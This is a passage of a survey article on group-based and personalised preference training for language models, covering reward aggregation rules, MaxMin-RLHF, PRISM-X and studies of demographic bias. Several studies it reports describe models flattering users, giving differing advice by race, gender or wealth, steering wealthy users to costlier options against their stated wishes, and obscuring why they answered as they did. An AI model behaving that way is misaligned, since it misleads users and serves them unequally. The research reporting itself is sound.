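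When the model can't tell the groups apart, the half-and-half rule is the best one for the worst-off group, but it closes the gap entirely by serving the majority less well. Knowing the group makes this tradeoff unnecessary in principle, so *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) puts the group's name in the prompt. Its method is also abbreviated to GRPO, but is unrelated to the algorithm above. Training then gives more weight to whichever groups the model serves badly. In simplified form, each round multiplies a group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η sets how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights to add up to one. With η at 1, two equally weighted groups with losses of 0.9 and 0.5 would have weights of 0.60 and 0.40 after one round, and 0.69 and 0.31 after two if the losses stayed the same. A correction for group size keeps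 groups with little data from losing influence.

Ramesh and colleagues tested this on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Accuracy for the worst-served country improved, and the differences between countries shrank. They acknowledge that focusing on the worst-served group may lower the average, and that the method helps little when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn. They treated each country's most popular answer as correct in the training data, so a country could count as well served even if the model never gave the views of people in the minority there.

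Another approach is to use separate reference models for different groups and penalize the trained model for drifting from them. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with majority and minority reference models while training a single model to predict user satisfaction. A single reference model that mostly reflected majority preferences could pull predictions for minority users back towards the majority.

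Giving a small group more weight can't make up for having too little data from it. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) studied an earlier method, MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a separate reward model for each group and then maximises the reward of the worst-off group. They simulated a majority that liked positive film reviews and a minority that liked concise ones, and varied the minority's share of the data. When that share was below about 20%, the minority's results fell well short of the majority's, because the method had too few examples to learn what the minority wanted.

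Mukherjee and colleagues learn a set of features from everyone's feedback and only a few weights from each group's own, much as LoRe does for individuals. The error in the estimated rewards then shrinks as the whole dataset grows, not just the minority's part of it. They report win rates up to 20% higher than MaxMin-RLHF's across tests on sentiment, mathematics and dialogue, with the clearest gains for small minorities. The benefit depends on the groups having something in common, because a minority whose preferences involve features that hardly matter to anyone else would still have to supply most of the evidence itself.

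## Does a model for each group serve people better than one shared model?

The answer depends partly on how good a shared model could be. In the earlier examples, each answer suited one group and failed the other, so a shared model had no good option. Often there is also a compromise. Here are invented rewards for three answers, with a majority of 70% of users and a minority of 30%:

| Answer | Majority | Minority | Average over users | Worst-off group |
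|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| Each group's favorite | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A shared model that maximizes the average reward gives everyone A, while one that protects the worst-off group gives everyone C. Separate models give each group its favorite, which benefits only the minority compared with A but raises each group's reward by 0.4 compared with C.

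These gains depend on sorting users correctly. In this example, a user who gets the wrong group's model receives a reward of 0, so if the system misplaces 10% of users, the average falls to 0.9. That is still much better than C. But if C were worth 0.95 to everyone, separate models would be worse than C on average once the system misplaced more than 5% of users.

### Rules between the average and the minimum

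Park and colleagues describe a family of rules for choosing a single answer for everybody. If N users give an answer rewards of r₁ to r_N, its combined reward is

(1/α) × ln[(e^(αr₁) + … + e^(αr_N)) / N]

At α = 0, the rule is defined as the plain average. As α falls towards −∞, the result approaches the lowest reward anyone gets. In the example, C scores 0.60 at every α because both groups like it equally. A scores 0.70 at α = 0, 0.58 at −1 and 0.24 at −5, and the choice switches from A to C at about α = −0.87.

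Park and colleagues chose this family because it meets six conditions from social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences. For example, the rules treat all users alike, ignore anyone who is indifferent between the options, and make the same choice if everyone's rewards rise by the same amount. If α is zero or negative, moving reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one never lowers the score. The conditions don't fix α, so someone still has to decide how much extra weight the worst-off should get.

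Comparisons also don't put the groups' rewards on a common scale, which these rules require. Adding 1 to all of the minority's rewards wouldn't change any choice the minority makes, but A would then be worth 1 to both groups, and protecting the worst-off would favor A over C. A developer has to set a common scale first, for instance by setting each group's least favorite answer to zero, as the table does. Separate models avoid this problem because a group's favorite answer is the same on any scale.

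With real people, the choice of rule sometimes matters less than in theory. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) had a model with 70 billion parameters write 16 candidate consensus statements from a group's opinions, then select the one with the highest predicted average agreement. Participants agreed with these statements more than with those of the baseline models, and so did the strongest dissenter in each group. Selecting statements by other rules made no reliable difference to the average or the lowest agreement. However, all 16 candidates were attempts at consensus, so there may have been few lopsided options like A and B that would lead the rules to different choices.

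### What ordinary training chooses

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and pairs drawn at random, ordinary preference training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats another. Ordinary preference training therefore maximises neither the average nor the minimum.

The majority in the example ranks the answers A, C, B, and the minority ranks them B, C, A. If people always choose the answer they like more, A beats each of the others 70% of the time, so its count is 0.7. C beats A 30% of the time and B 70%, so its count is 0.5. B's count is 0.3. Training therefore favors A, as the average does.

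If C's reward rises to 0.9 for both groups, C has the best average, 0.9 compared with A's 0.7. But nobody's ranking has changed, so training still favors A, which gives the majority 0.1 more than C would and the minority 0.9 less. The Pell Grant example has the same structure.

The result also depends on which other answers people compare. Suppose C is worth 0.6 again, and two mediocre answers, D and E, are added that are worth 0.5 and 0.4 to everyone. A still beats each rival 70% of the time. C beats A 30% of the time, B 70% of the time, and D and E always, which raises its count to 0.75. Training now favors C, although nobody's opinion of A, B or C has changed.

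Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that a Borda count can reward lying. Suppose the groups were 60% and 40% of users. If everyone is honest, A wins with 0.6 to C's 0.5. But if minority users pretend to like C better than B, C's count rises to 0.7, and they get C instead of A. Park and colleagues propose charging labellers in a way that makes honesty their best strategy. Separate models would give users less reason to lie, since the groups wouldn't be competing over one answer.

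Borda counts rank answers by their average reward when people's disagreements about every answer follow the same pattern, so that no answer is more divisive than another. When some answers are more divisive, no method can always recover that order from comparisons alone. A Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences, which hurts the low-income students in the Pell Grant example but could also limit the influence of a small group of fanatics.

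Developers can detect when a single reward hides disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of rewards for each answer instead of one number. They used a dataset in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The answers explained 89% of the variation in rewards in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined without marking which was which. A developer could use this measure to find topics where separate models might be worthwhile.

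### The impossibility result in MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved a lower bound on how far a model trained on a single reward falls short for a given group. The gap is the difference between the group's reward from its own best model and its reward from the shared one. In simplified form,

gap ≥ constant × ε × (1 − η)

Here η is the group's share of the feedback, and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. With only two groups, ε is the difference between their choice probabilities. In the earlier example, where the majority chooses A 90% of the time and the minority 10%, ε is 0.8. The product ε × (1 − η) is then 0.56 for the minority and 0.24 for the majority. (The proof sketch squares the mismatch between the rewards, but the final formula doesn't, so the direction of the result is safer than its exact rate.)

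Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result because no single reward can be ideal for every distinctive group. They still train one shared model rather than one for each group, by repeatedly finding the group with the lowest reward and improving the model for that group.

The max-min method was first tried on a small model that wrote film reviews. In the simulated feedback, 80% of users wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that were too long, while the max-min method produced reviews that were both positive and short. A good compromise was available in this case because a review can easily be both.

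In a larger test, GPT-4 played two groups of users with different preferences, and Chakraborty and colleagues varied how many came from each. They measured how often the reward model predicted a group's choices, and how often GPT-4, judging by that group's preferences, favored the tuned model over the original:

| Training | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
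|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, groups 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max-min | | | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Once the majority was twice as large as the minority, the reward model did worse than random guessing on the minority's preferences. The max-min model served the minority best without obviously serving the majority worse. The win rates come from only 50 prompts, so each has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, but two other pairs of groups gave similar results. The experiments didn't compare max-min training with separate models, which could serve each group at least as well with enough data.

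### Later replies

Chakraborty and colleagues were concerned about minorities, while Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked in *Distortion of AI Alignment* whether preference training serves people well even on average. They define distortion as the best achievable average reward divided by the trained model's average reward, so 1 is perfect and 2 means users get, on average, half the reward they could.

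Their users sometimes choose the answer they like less, especially when they like the two almost equally. This noise is useful because it helps distinguish weak preferences from strong ones. For example, a majority user who gains only 0.1 from A will choose C nearly half the time. If people chose more consistently, their choices would reveal less about how much they care.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and people choose between two answers with probability σ(c × gap), where c measures how consistent they are. With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

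(c/2) × (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c))

This bound is 1.08 for c = 1 and 2.53 for c = 5. Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning from human feedback achieves it. Nash learning searches for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote. For large c, RLHF and DPO can do about twice as badly, even without a limit on drift from the starting model. With such a limit, their worst case grows exponentially with c or is unbounded, depending on how the developer picks the pairs.

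Nash learning still gives minorities little protection. In the example with A, B and C, A wins 70% of votes against either alternative, so Nash learning always gives A. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) notes that when people are split almost evenly between two answers, both RLHF and Nash learning always give the one with slightly more support.

These limits apply when everyone gets the same mixture of answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) is a reply that removes this restriction.

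The GLHF method also handles people who belong to several groups, such as a coffee expert who has children. Training a separate model for every combination of groups quickly becomes impractical, because ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations. GLHF instead keeps one mixture of answers for each group and gives each user a weighted blend of their groups' mixtures. After each comparison by a user, it updates the mixtures for all of that user's groups.

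Brodkey and colleagues proved that, with enough data, every group gets at least the protection that Nash learning guarantees the population as a whole. If a group's members nearly agree on a favorite, the group's distortion approaches 1. Reaching the same accuracy takes ten times as many comparisons overall for a group with 5% of users as for one with 50%. If group membership contains no information about preferences, the guarantee is no better than for a shared model.

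They tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. From each person's ratings, they simulated a single comparison for training, then measured how much each of six overlapping groups would enjoy the coffees it got. They repeated the exercise with six answers to the question of why the sky is blue, which Claude Haiku 4.5 rated while playing different people. The table gives the average distortion for the worst-served group:

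| Method | Coffees, rated by people | Answers, rated by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Knowing the groups helped in both cases. But for the worst-served coffee drinkers, picking a coffee at random was better than either shared method and nearly as good as GLHF. Shared training raised average enjoyment but made several groups worse off. The test also somewhat favors methods that use groups, because the researchers had looked at a tenth of the data and deliberately included some groups with unusual tastes. The coffee ratings came from real people, but nobody in the study tried a language model tuned to their group.

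### PRISM-X, a blind test with the original participants

The best human evidence on personalised training comes from PRISM-X, which Kirk and colleagues published in May 2026. In late 2023, the participants in the PRISM dataset rated answers from 21 language models. Nearly two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to try models trained on those ratings.

Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which. The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The pooled model was the same Llama model after DPO training on everyone's PRISM ratings. The individual model used Li and colleagues' method, with an embedding for each participant. The prompted model received a description of the participant, based either on demographics alone or on a fuller profile GPT-4o wrote from their answers and past choices.

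The participants held four conversations with each model: one on any subject, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing. They began by sending the same message to all four models and picking the best reply. They then talked to the models for at least two minutes, ranked and rated them, and stated how much they would pay for a weekly subscription. The last two columns compare each model with the generic one:

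| Model | Chosen after the first reply | Rating out of 100 | Weekly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | | |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Training on human feedback clearly helped, but three-quarters of the improvement in ratings came from pooled feedback. When people's first choice was either the individual or the pooled model, they chose the individual one about 53% of the time, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.054). After full conversations, the two models differed significantly in ratings (1.5 points, p = 0.035) but not in how often people ranked them first (p = 0.31).

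The prompted model did worse than the generic one, partly because its replies were shorter. Kirk and colleagues used small open models and didn't optimise the prompts, so this result doesn't show that prompting would fail with the best current models.

### What people rewarded

Both trained models wrote longer first replies than the generic model, about 355 characters against 306, and each additional 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being chosen by 1.57. Adjusting for length reduced the pooled model's advantage over the generic model much more than it reduced the individual model's, so individual tuning seems to have done more than make replies longer.

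A language model also scored the conversations for several traits on a scale from 1 to 10. The trained models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two for sycophancy, 0.63 for relationship-seeking (acting like a friend) and 0.46 for giving specific answers. With length held constant, ratings were 2.3 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy, 1.1 for relationship-seeking and 4.9 for specificity.

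Multiplying the figures for sycophancy gives about 1.1 rating points, not far below the 1.5-point gap between the individual and pooled models. This rough calculation from correlations suggests that a gain of this size doesn't necessarily mean better advice. Training a model for each group wouldn't solve this problem, because a model trained on one group's approval can learn to flatter that group.

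### Simulated users miss the difference

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using the person's demographics, values and stated preferences. In one version, it ranked the participant's actual conversations. In the other, it held its own conversations with the four models and ranked those. As a benchmark for human consistency, they checked how often the model that a participant rated highest was also the one they ranked first:

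| | Participants | GPT-4o ranking real conversations | GPT-4o holding its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the participant's favorite (chance is 25%) | 68.8% | 40.1% | 32.3% |
| Ranked the model in the first position best | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Ranked the model in the last position best | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

Like the real users, the simulated users preferred the two trained models to the generic one, and the generic model to the prompted one. But when GPT-4o ranked the real conversations, it put the pooled model ahead of the individual one, whereas people had slightly preferred the individual model. Simulation was accurate enough to show that training helps, but not to show whether personalisation adds anything.

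The conversations also differed. Simulated users flattered the models, wrote in polished prose and chose safe subjects such as remote work, while real participants brought up abortion and immigration. The simulated users resembled one another much more than real people do. GPT-4o with a written persona is a fairly simple simulator, and newer ones may do better.

Much of the evidence for group methods comes from simulated users with distinct preferences. In tests of MaxMin-RLHF, the algorithm put every user in the right group after four rounds, which is unlikely with people who contradict themselves and only partly agree with their group. Such tests can show that a method recovers groups when they exist, but not whether real users form such groups or how much those users would gain.

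### What the small gain implies for groups

PRISM-X didn't test a separate model for each group, but its "individual" model came closer to that than the name suggests. It treated each participant as a mixture of ten shared vectors, and Kirk and colleagues' training settings list it as a cluster model with ten clusters.

A mixture can represent anything that single membership can, and more, so replacing the mixtures with ten groups and changing nothing else would probably not have helped much. It might have helped a little if the individual mixtures had fitted noise. However, the participants also shared all the model's other weights, and half of the training objective was to please a generic user. Groups with their own adapters could differ more than these participants' models did.

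Kirk and colleagues offer some explanations for the small gain, and the study's design suggests others. One is weak data. PRISM has about 46 ratings per person, spread over about five conversations on subjects that each person chose. The data was also old, but that may not have mattered much, because 92% of participants agreed that the preferences they wrote down in 2023 still represented them. If the problem is too little data per person, grouping should help, because it pools feedback from similar people.

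The model may also have had too little room to adapt, because it had only 8 billion parameters and its instructions limited answers to around 50 words. That limit ruled out long answers for people who wanted them, and would also make it hard to adjust answers to a user's expertise. A larger model with no word limit might benefit more from either individual or group tuning.

Another possibility is that people mostly agree. The participants came from many countries but were disproportionately white, Western and fluent in English, and nearly everyone may prefer a specific, friendly answer to a vague one. The results by subject are consistent with this, since individual tuning did not help significantly more in conversations about values or controversies, where one would expect disagreement to matter most. But LoRe predicted PRISM participants' choices much better than a shared reward learned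 from pooled feedback did, so the data does seem to contain differences that a shared reward misses. Predicting a choice between two existing answers may be easier than writing an answer that someone likes noticeably more.

Finally, participants may have returned to similar subjects, so their prompts may already have revealed what they wanted. This can't fully explain the pooled model's success, because its advantage was about as large on emotional wellbeing, a subject the original study hadn't covered. To the extent that it does, grouping people by their queries would add little, but grouping them by their feedback could still help.

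### Has anyone tested group models on people?

No published blind trial appears to have asked people to compare a model tuned to their group with one trained on the same feedback pooled across groups. Mondal and colleagues had human evaluators compare rubric-based answers, but only with answers from an unmodified model or answers based on guessed criteria. The experiments with Reddit labellers used real people's choices, but tested only how well reward models predicted those choices.

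The measured benefit of personalisation depends heavily on the baseline. In PRISM-X, the individual model's advantage over the generic model was four times its advantage over the pooled one. Shenfeld and colleagues' volunteers compared personalised answers only with GPT-4o's default ones. A trial that compared group models only with a generic model could show a large benefit even if grouping users contributed nothing.

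Such a trial would also have to be large. If people truly preferred the group model 53% to 47%, an 80% chance of detecting this would require about 2,200 head-to-head choices. PRISM-X had only about 1,200 first choices that went to either the individual or the pooled model, which helps explain its borderline result. Including models trained for randomly assigned groups of the same sizes would also help, since an advantage over those could only come from how people were grouped.

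## Whose preferences do the groups encode, and who is left out?

A group's model can learn only from members who show what they want, and most show very little. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a chat tool for programmers over nine weeks. They rated about 200 of its roughly 36,000 answers, or 0.6%. A developer who trained on those ratings would be inferring each group's preferences from a few of its members.

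### Who gives feedback?

People who rate answers aren't a random sample of users. If 80% of users like an answer, but only 1% of those users rate it, compared with 10% of those who don't like it, then only 29% of the ratings are positive. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system whose ratings implied 34% satisfaction when a corrected estimate was 83%, though these figures come from Morandi and Viswanathan's own earlier publication.

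They also simulated biased ratings on a public dataset, where the plain average differed from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their correction clusters conversations by topic, estimates quality within each topic, and weights the topics by how common they are. It reduced the error to 4 to 13 points when the researchers supplied rough figures for how often people leave positive and negative ratings. Without those figures, similar methods were off by 22 to 33 points, because a shortage of positive ratings could mean either that the answers were bad or that satisfied people didn't rate them.

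Developers can also look for praise and complaints in users' next messages, as Mondal and colleagues did. That covers people who never click a rating button, but not those who give up and leave.

The preferences that groups encode also depend on which answers people can choose from. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) argues that existing ways of collecting feedback can't capture certain preferences. For example, if every answer about grief is secular, a person's choice between them can't show that they wanted a religious one.

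Even a balanced set of answers and a high response rate may not help a small minority. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, cites the argument that majority votes can be systematically wrong when the people a statement targets are a minority of the labellers. If a tenth of labellers recognise a coded insult and the rest think it harmless, a majority of three random labellers will call it harmless 97% of the time, and a majority of nine will do so 99.9% of the time.

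### Minorities within groups

The same thing can happen inside a group. Suppose 1,000 new parents ask for advice about work. Answer A encourages them to go back to their jobs, and answer B encourages them to stay at home. An algorithm has already split them into a secular group and a religious one, based on their past conversations. The numbers are invented:

| Group | Want A | Want B | Shared model gives | Group's model gives |
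|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 630 | 70 | A | A |
| Religious | 120 | 180 | A | B |

The shared model gives 750 people the answer they want, and the group models give it to 810. But the 120 religious parents who want A get it only from the shared model. They agree with most users overall, but they lose their preferred answer under the group models because the algorithm put them with people who resemble them in other ways. The 70 secular parents who want B get A in both cases.

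More groups might separate these minorities, but someone has to request them, and the algorithm has to divide people along the right line. Measures of overall fit don't account for how much a disagreement matters. Suppose a developer wants two groups from 1,000 users. Half of the users choose bullet points 85% of the time and the other half 60%. 980 of the users choose secular advice 90% of the time, and the remaining 20, who are religious, choose it 10% of the time. If everyone makes one comparison of each kind, splitting users by their taste for bullet points raises the expected total log-likelihood by 40, while separating the 20 religious users raises it by 34. Of these two splits, Park and colleagues' objective would favor the one based on bullet points, leaving the 20 in groups where nearly everyone else usually prefers secular advice.

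### People on the border and in several groups

Users near the boundary between two groups can lose the most from being grouped. Suppose one group's model writes 100 words, the other's writes 400, and a shared model writes 250. The shared model would be within 10 words of what two users want if one prefers 240 words and the other 260. Grouping separates them, so the first gets answers that are 140 words too short and the second gets answers that are 140 words too long, even though they want almost the same length.

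Partial membership solves this for length, because a medium-length answer makes sense. It works less well when a person's groups call for different things. If 10% of users have diabetes, 5% fast during Ramadan, and the two are independent, only five users in a thousand are in both groups. A system that allows one group per person has to ignore either the illness or the fast. Brodkey and colleagues' method would mix the answers that suit each group. But someone with diabetes who plans to fast needs advice on doing so safely, and that advice may not be a favorite in either group.

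### When topics reveal identity

Groups formed without demographic data can still correlate with demographics. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, analysed the topics that PRISM participants chose and found that younger people talked more about finding a job, women more about recipes, and Black participants more about religion.

The link between a cluster's topic and its members' demographics is usually loose. Suppose 12% of users are Black, and 30% of them write about religion, compared with 15% of everyone else. Black users then make up 21% of the people who write about religion. A cluster built on that topic overrepresents them, but a model that treated everyone in the cluster as Black would be wrong about nearly four in five.

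Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether two models give different advice to people with different identities. They placed each of 8,011 real PRISM conversations before questions about medicine, law, government benefits, politics and pay, where the right answer didn't depend on who was asking. In some of these fields, the models' answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and White users, or between women and men. The models were less likely to advise older users to see a doctor about the same symptoms, and less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits.

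With thousands of conversations, however, even tiny differences can be statistically significant. The largest average gap in recommended salary that Kearney and colleagues found was just over $400. Neplenbroek and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other models and a second, larger set of conversations. Where groups differed significantly, the salary gap between the two most distinct groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. On yes-or-no questions, the most distinct groups got different answers to at most 2.5 questions out of 50. By contrast, recommended salaries could differ by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

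The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's identity did. Models recommended higher salaries after a chat about luxury travel and lower ones after a chat about tight budgets or job hunting. The models probably weren't inferring who the user was. When Neplenbroek and colleagues asked a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, to infer seven traits from a conversation, it did better than always naming the most common category for only two of them, gender and English proficiency. Including the topic in the analysis reduced the influence of demographic traits by about 14%, so topics explain only part of the already small gaps between groups.

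These findings are reassuring about short conversations with today's shared models, but less so about group-specific models. If a developer put job hunters in their own group, an effect that now varies between conversations could become consistent in that group's model. Younger people would then get worse salary advice more often, even though nobody had recorded their age.

### Answering a stereotype

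Chatbots' recommendations can change more when a user's race is stated than when it is only implied. For *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues sent about 120,000 artificial requests for university or neighbourhood recommendations to several chatbots of the time. When a request stated the user's race, the chatbots recommended places with more people of that race. Mentioning an activity or organisation associated with a racial group had a smaller effect in the same direction, and dialect had little or no effect.

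Dialect did affect the reasons the chatbots gave. They stressed lenient admissions to users writing in a Hispanic dialect and part-time work to those writing in a Black one, although all the students described similar grades and worries about cost. Requests without any cues about the user's background produced much the same recommendations as requests from White users. Other users therefore had to reveal more about themselves to get equally suitable suggestions, and they risked being stereotyped if they did.

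Asking the chatbot whether it took race into account isn't a reliable check. Kantharuban and colleagues found that the replies obscured race's influence. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) used a classifier to read the internal activity of one model, Llama. In conversations with stereotypically Asian content, the classifier came to identify the user as Asian 24.6% of the time, compared with never in conversations without stereotypes. But when the researchers asked models directly about the user, the models' answers mentioned the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time.

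A stored profile can also affect how well a model understands someone. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), adding a user profile significantly changed the performance of 11 of 15 models on tests of emotional reasoning, usually for the worse. The models changed their answers more often for people who faced economic or social barriers than for wealthy, well-connected people.

Generalizing from any one of these experiments is risky because the results depend on how the model learns about the user. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that conversation histories often led to lower scores for White users and higher ones for Black users, but on two tests the pattern reversed when users stated their race.

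### Steering by wealth

Inferred wealth can have much larger effects than those of race or gender in the conversation experiments. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) created 32 fictional people with different finances, jobs, health, neighbourhoods and recent life events. They gave 13 AI agents access to these people's profiles or emails, then made the same requests on behalf of each person. The agents recommended flights, health insurance or graduate programmes from fixed lists of 200 options.

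Eight of the 13 agents systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier people. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps, at $198 per flight and $284 a month for insurance. On average, the flights recommended to wealthier people cost $85 more than those agents chose without any personal information, and the flights recommended to poorer people cost $51 less.

Some of this could be good personalisation, since a wealthy traveller may well prefer a better seat. But some agents still steered wealthier users towards more expensive options when those users had asked for the cheapest one. A developer who saw only that rich users tend to pay more could easily build the same mistake into a group-specific model.

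Withholding sensitive information from an agent helps only if the right details are withheld. When Priyanshu and colleagues hid people's employment details, GPT-5.5's insurance gap rose from $122 to $171 a month, apparently because the agent relied more on the remaining financial details. Hiding the financial details reduced the flight gaps from between $92 and $198 to at most $17. However, much of the gap remained when agents had no profile and could only read emails, and a developer can't remove every sign of wealth from an inbox by deleting one field.

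The researchers designed these people's data to signal wealth clearly, while most PRISM conversations contain little information about the user. A real person's long chat history probably falls between the two, so neither set of results shows how strongly a group built from such histories would correlate with class.

### Values that are harder to serve

Some people's values are hard to serve even when the system has an exact description of them. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (November 2026) used questionnaire answers from 959 Americans to score each person on 19 values, such as achievement, security and tolerance, relative to that person's own average.

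Their system multiplies a person's score on each value by that value's relevance to the request (0, 0.5 or 1) and selects the two highest results. Suppose someone is considering a promotion that would mean moving away from a sick parent. They score 1.2 for achievement, 0.8 for independence and −0.3 for caring, and the relevances are 1, 0.5 and 1, so the results are 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3. The system then instructs the model to emphasise achievement and independence and to give caring less weight.

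Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested several methods with 152 of the profiles and Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how closely the ranking of values in the model's advice matched the user's own ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship:

| What the system used | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity in the prompt | 0.133 |
| All 19 value scores in the prompt | 0.292 |
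| Only the selected values in the prompt | 0.372 |
| Selected values in the prompt, plus an adapter trained for each | 0.522 |

Demographic details made almost no difference, which suggests that demographic groups are a poor substitute for knowing what individuals value. The researchers also warn that population-based methods can stereotype people by assuming that everyone in a group is alike.

The gains were also uneven. Users who put power, status or achievement first were the hardest to serve under every method. Across sets of users sorted by their top value, correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.24 without personalisation and from 0.41 to 0.61 with the best method. Every set gained, but the gap between the best and worst served fell only from 0.28 to 0.20.

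Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model's cautious and prosocial defaults are responsible. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* similarly notes that, for opinions, the choice of base model sometimes matters more than any demographic details in the prompt. A developer therefore partly decides who will be well served before any user gives feedback. Whether the model ought to serve a desire for power as faithfully as a desire to help others is a separate question.

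Language models wrote the dilemmas and rated the values in the advice, so the exact correlations deserve some caution. Human readers noticed a smaller change. Selecting values in the prompt raised their average rating of how strongly the advice expressed those values from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale.

### Exaggerating to get one's way

So far, everyone's feedback has been sincere. Park and colleagues give an example in which one labeller gains by exaggerating. Labellers divide 100% between two answers according to how much they like each. One labeller honestly gives 60% to the first answer and 40% to the second, while everyone else gives them 20% and 80%. The rule for combining their opinions takes the lowest share that anyone gave each answer, then rescales the two results to add up to one:

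| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest shares, everyone honest | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Combined result | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Lowest shares, one labeller claims 13/15 and 2/15 | 0.2 | 2/15 |
| Combined result | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The labeller wants a result of 0.6, and by reporting 13/15 (about 0.87) instead, they move the combined result from 1/3 to 0.6. This works whether there are five other labellers or five million. The rule protects dissenters by giving each person something close to a veto, which also lets one labeller shift the result by exaggerating.

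Averaging is much safer in a large population. With 1,000 labellers, the same exaggeration would move the average by less than 0.0003. But dividing people into groups gives each person's feedback more weight, so in a group of ten the same exaggeration would move the average by about 0.027. Organised campaigns benefit more. Fifty people who coordinate their feedback make up 0.5% of 10,000 users but a quarter of a group of 200, if they can all get into that group.

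Park and colleagues propose charging each labeller according to how much they worsen the combined result for others. They suggest that a government could collect the charge through taxes, or a company through its payments to labellers. It seems harder to charge ordinary users for a misleading thumbs-up.

### Do choices show what people value?

Even honest choices may be a poor guide to what people value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the "preferentist" approach, which aims to satisfy people's preferences and treats them as an adequate representation of their values.

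The case for deferring to people's choices is strong. Adults usually know more about their own lives than a company does, and anyone who overrides their choices needs a justification. Choices also leave a record that others can check, whereas someone could excuse almost anything by claiming to know what users "really" value.

Inferring preferences from choices requires an assumption about how well people choose. The formula σ(c × gap) gives the probability that a person chooses A over B, where the gap is how much more they value A and c is their consistency. If someone chooses A 90% of the time, a gap of 2.2 with c = 1 fits their choices. A gap of −2.2 with c = −1 fits equally well, but would mean that they value B more and usually choose against their own values. The choices alone can't rule out this second reading, which would be strange in most cases but is less strange for someone who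 keeps asking for reassurance that they later regret.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, often in response to a particular situation. A person may have no settled view of how much honesty to give up for kindness, but must still choose when asked to compare a frank answer with a gentle one. A reward model then treats that choice as evidence of a fixed trade-off between honesty and kindness.

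Chatbot logs give some support to this criticism. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort people's beliefs, judge for them what is right, or make decisions for them that depend on their values. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations, users rated those with moderate or severe potential for harm more positively than average. Some users who sent messages that Claude had written for them later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

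The ratings were not necessarily mistaken, since the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm and acknowledge that many people may want to defer to an assistant. Still, a group model trained on approval could learn to make decisions for its members that they would rather have made themselves.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an AI system with standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have everyone affected negotiate them. A teacher, for example, should follow the norms of good teaching even when a pupil would rather be given the answers. The hard part is deciding who takes part in the negotiation. In practice, a company might write the standards itself, and then its preferences would replace its users'.

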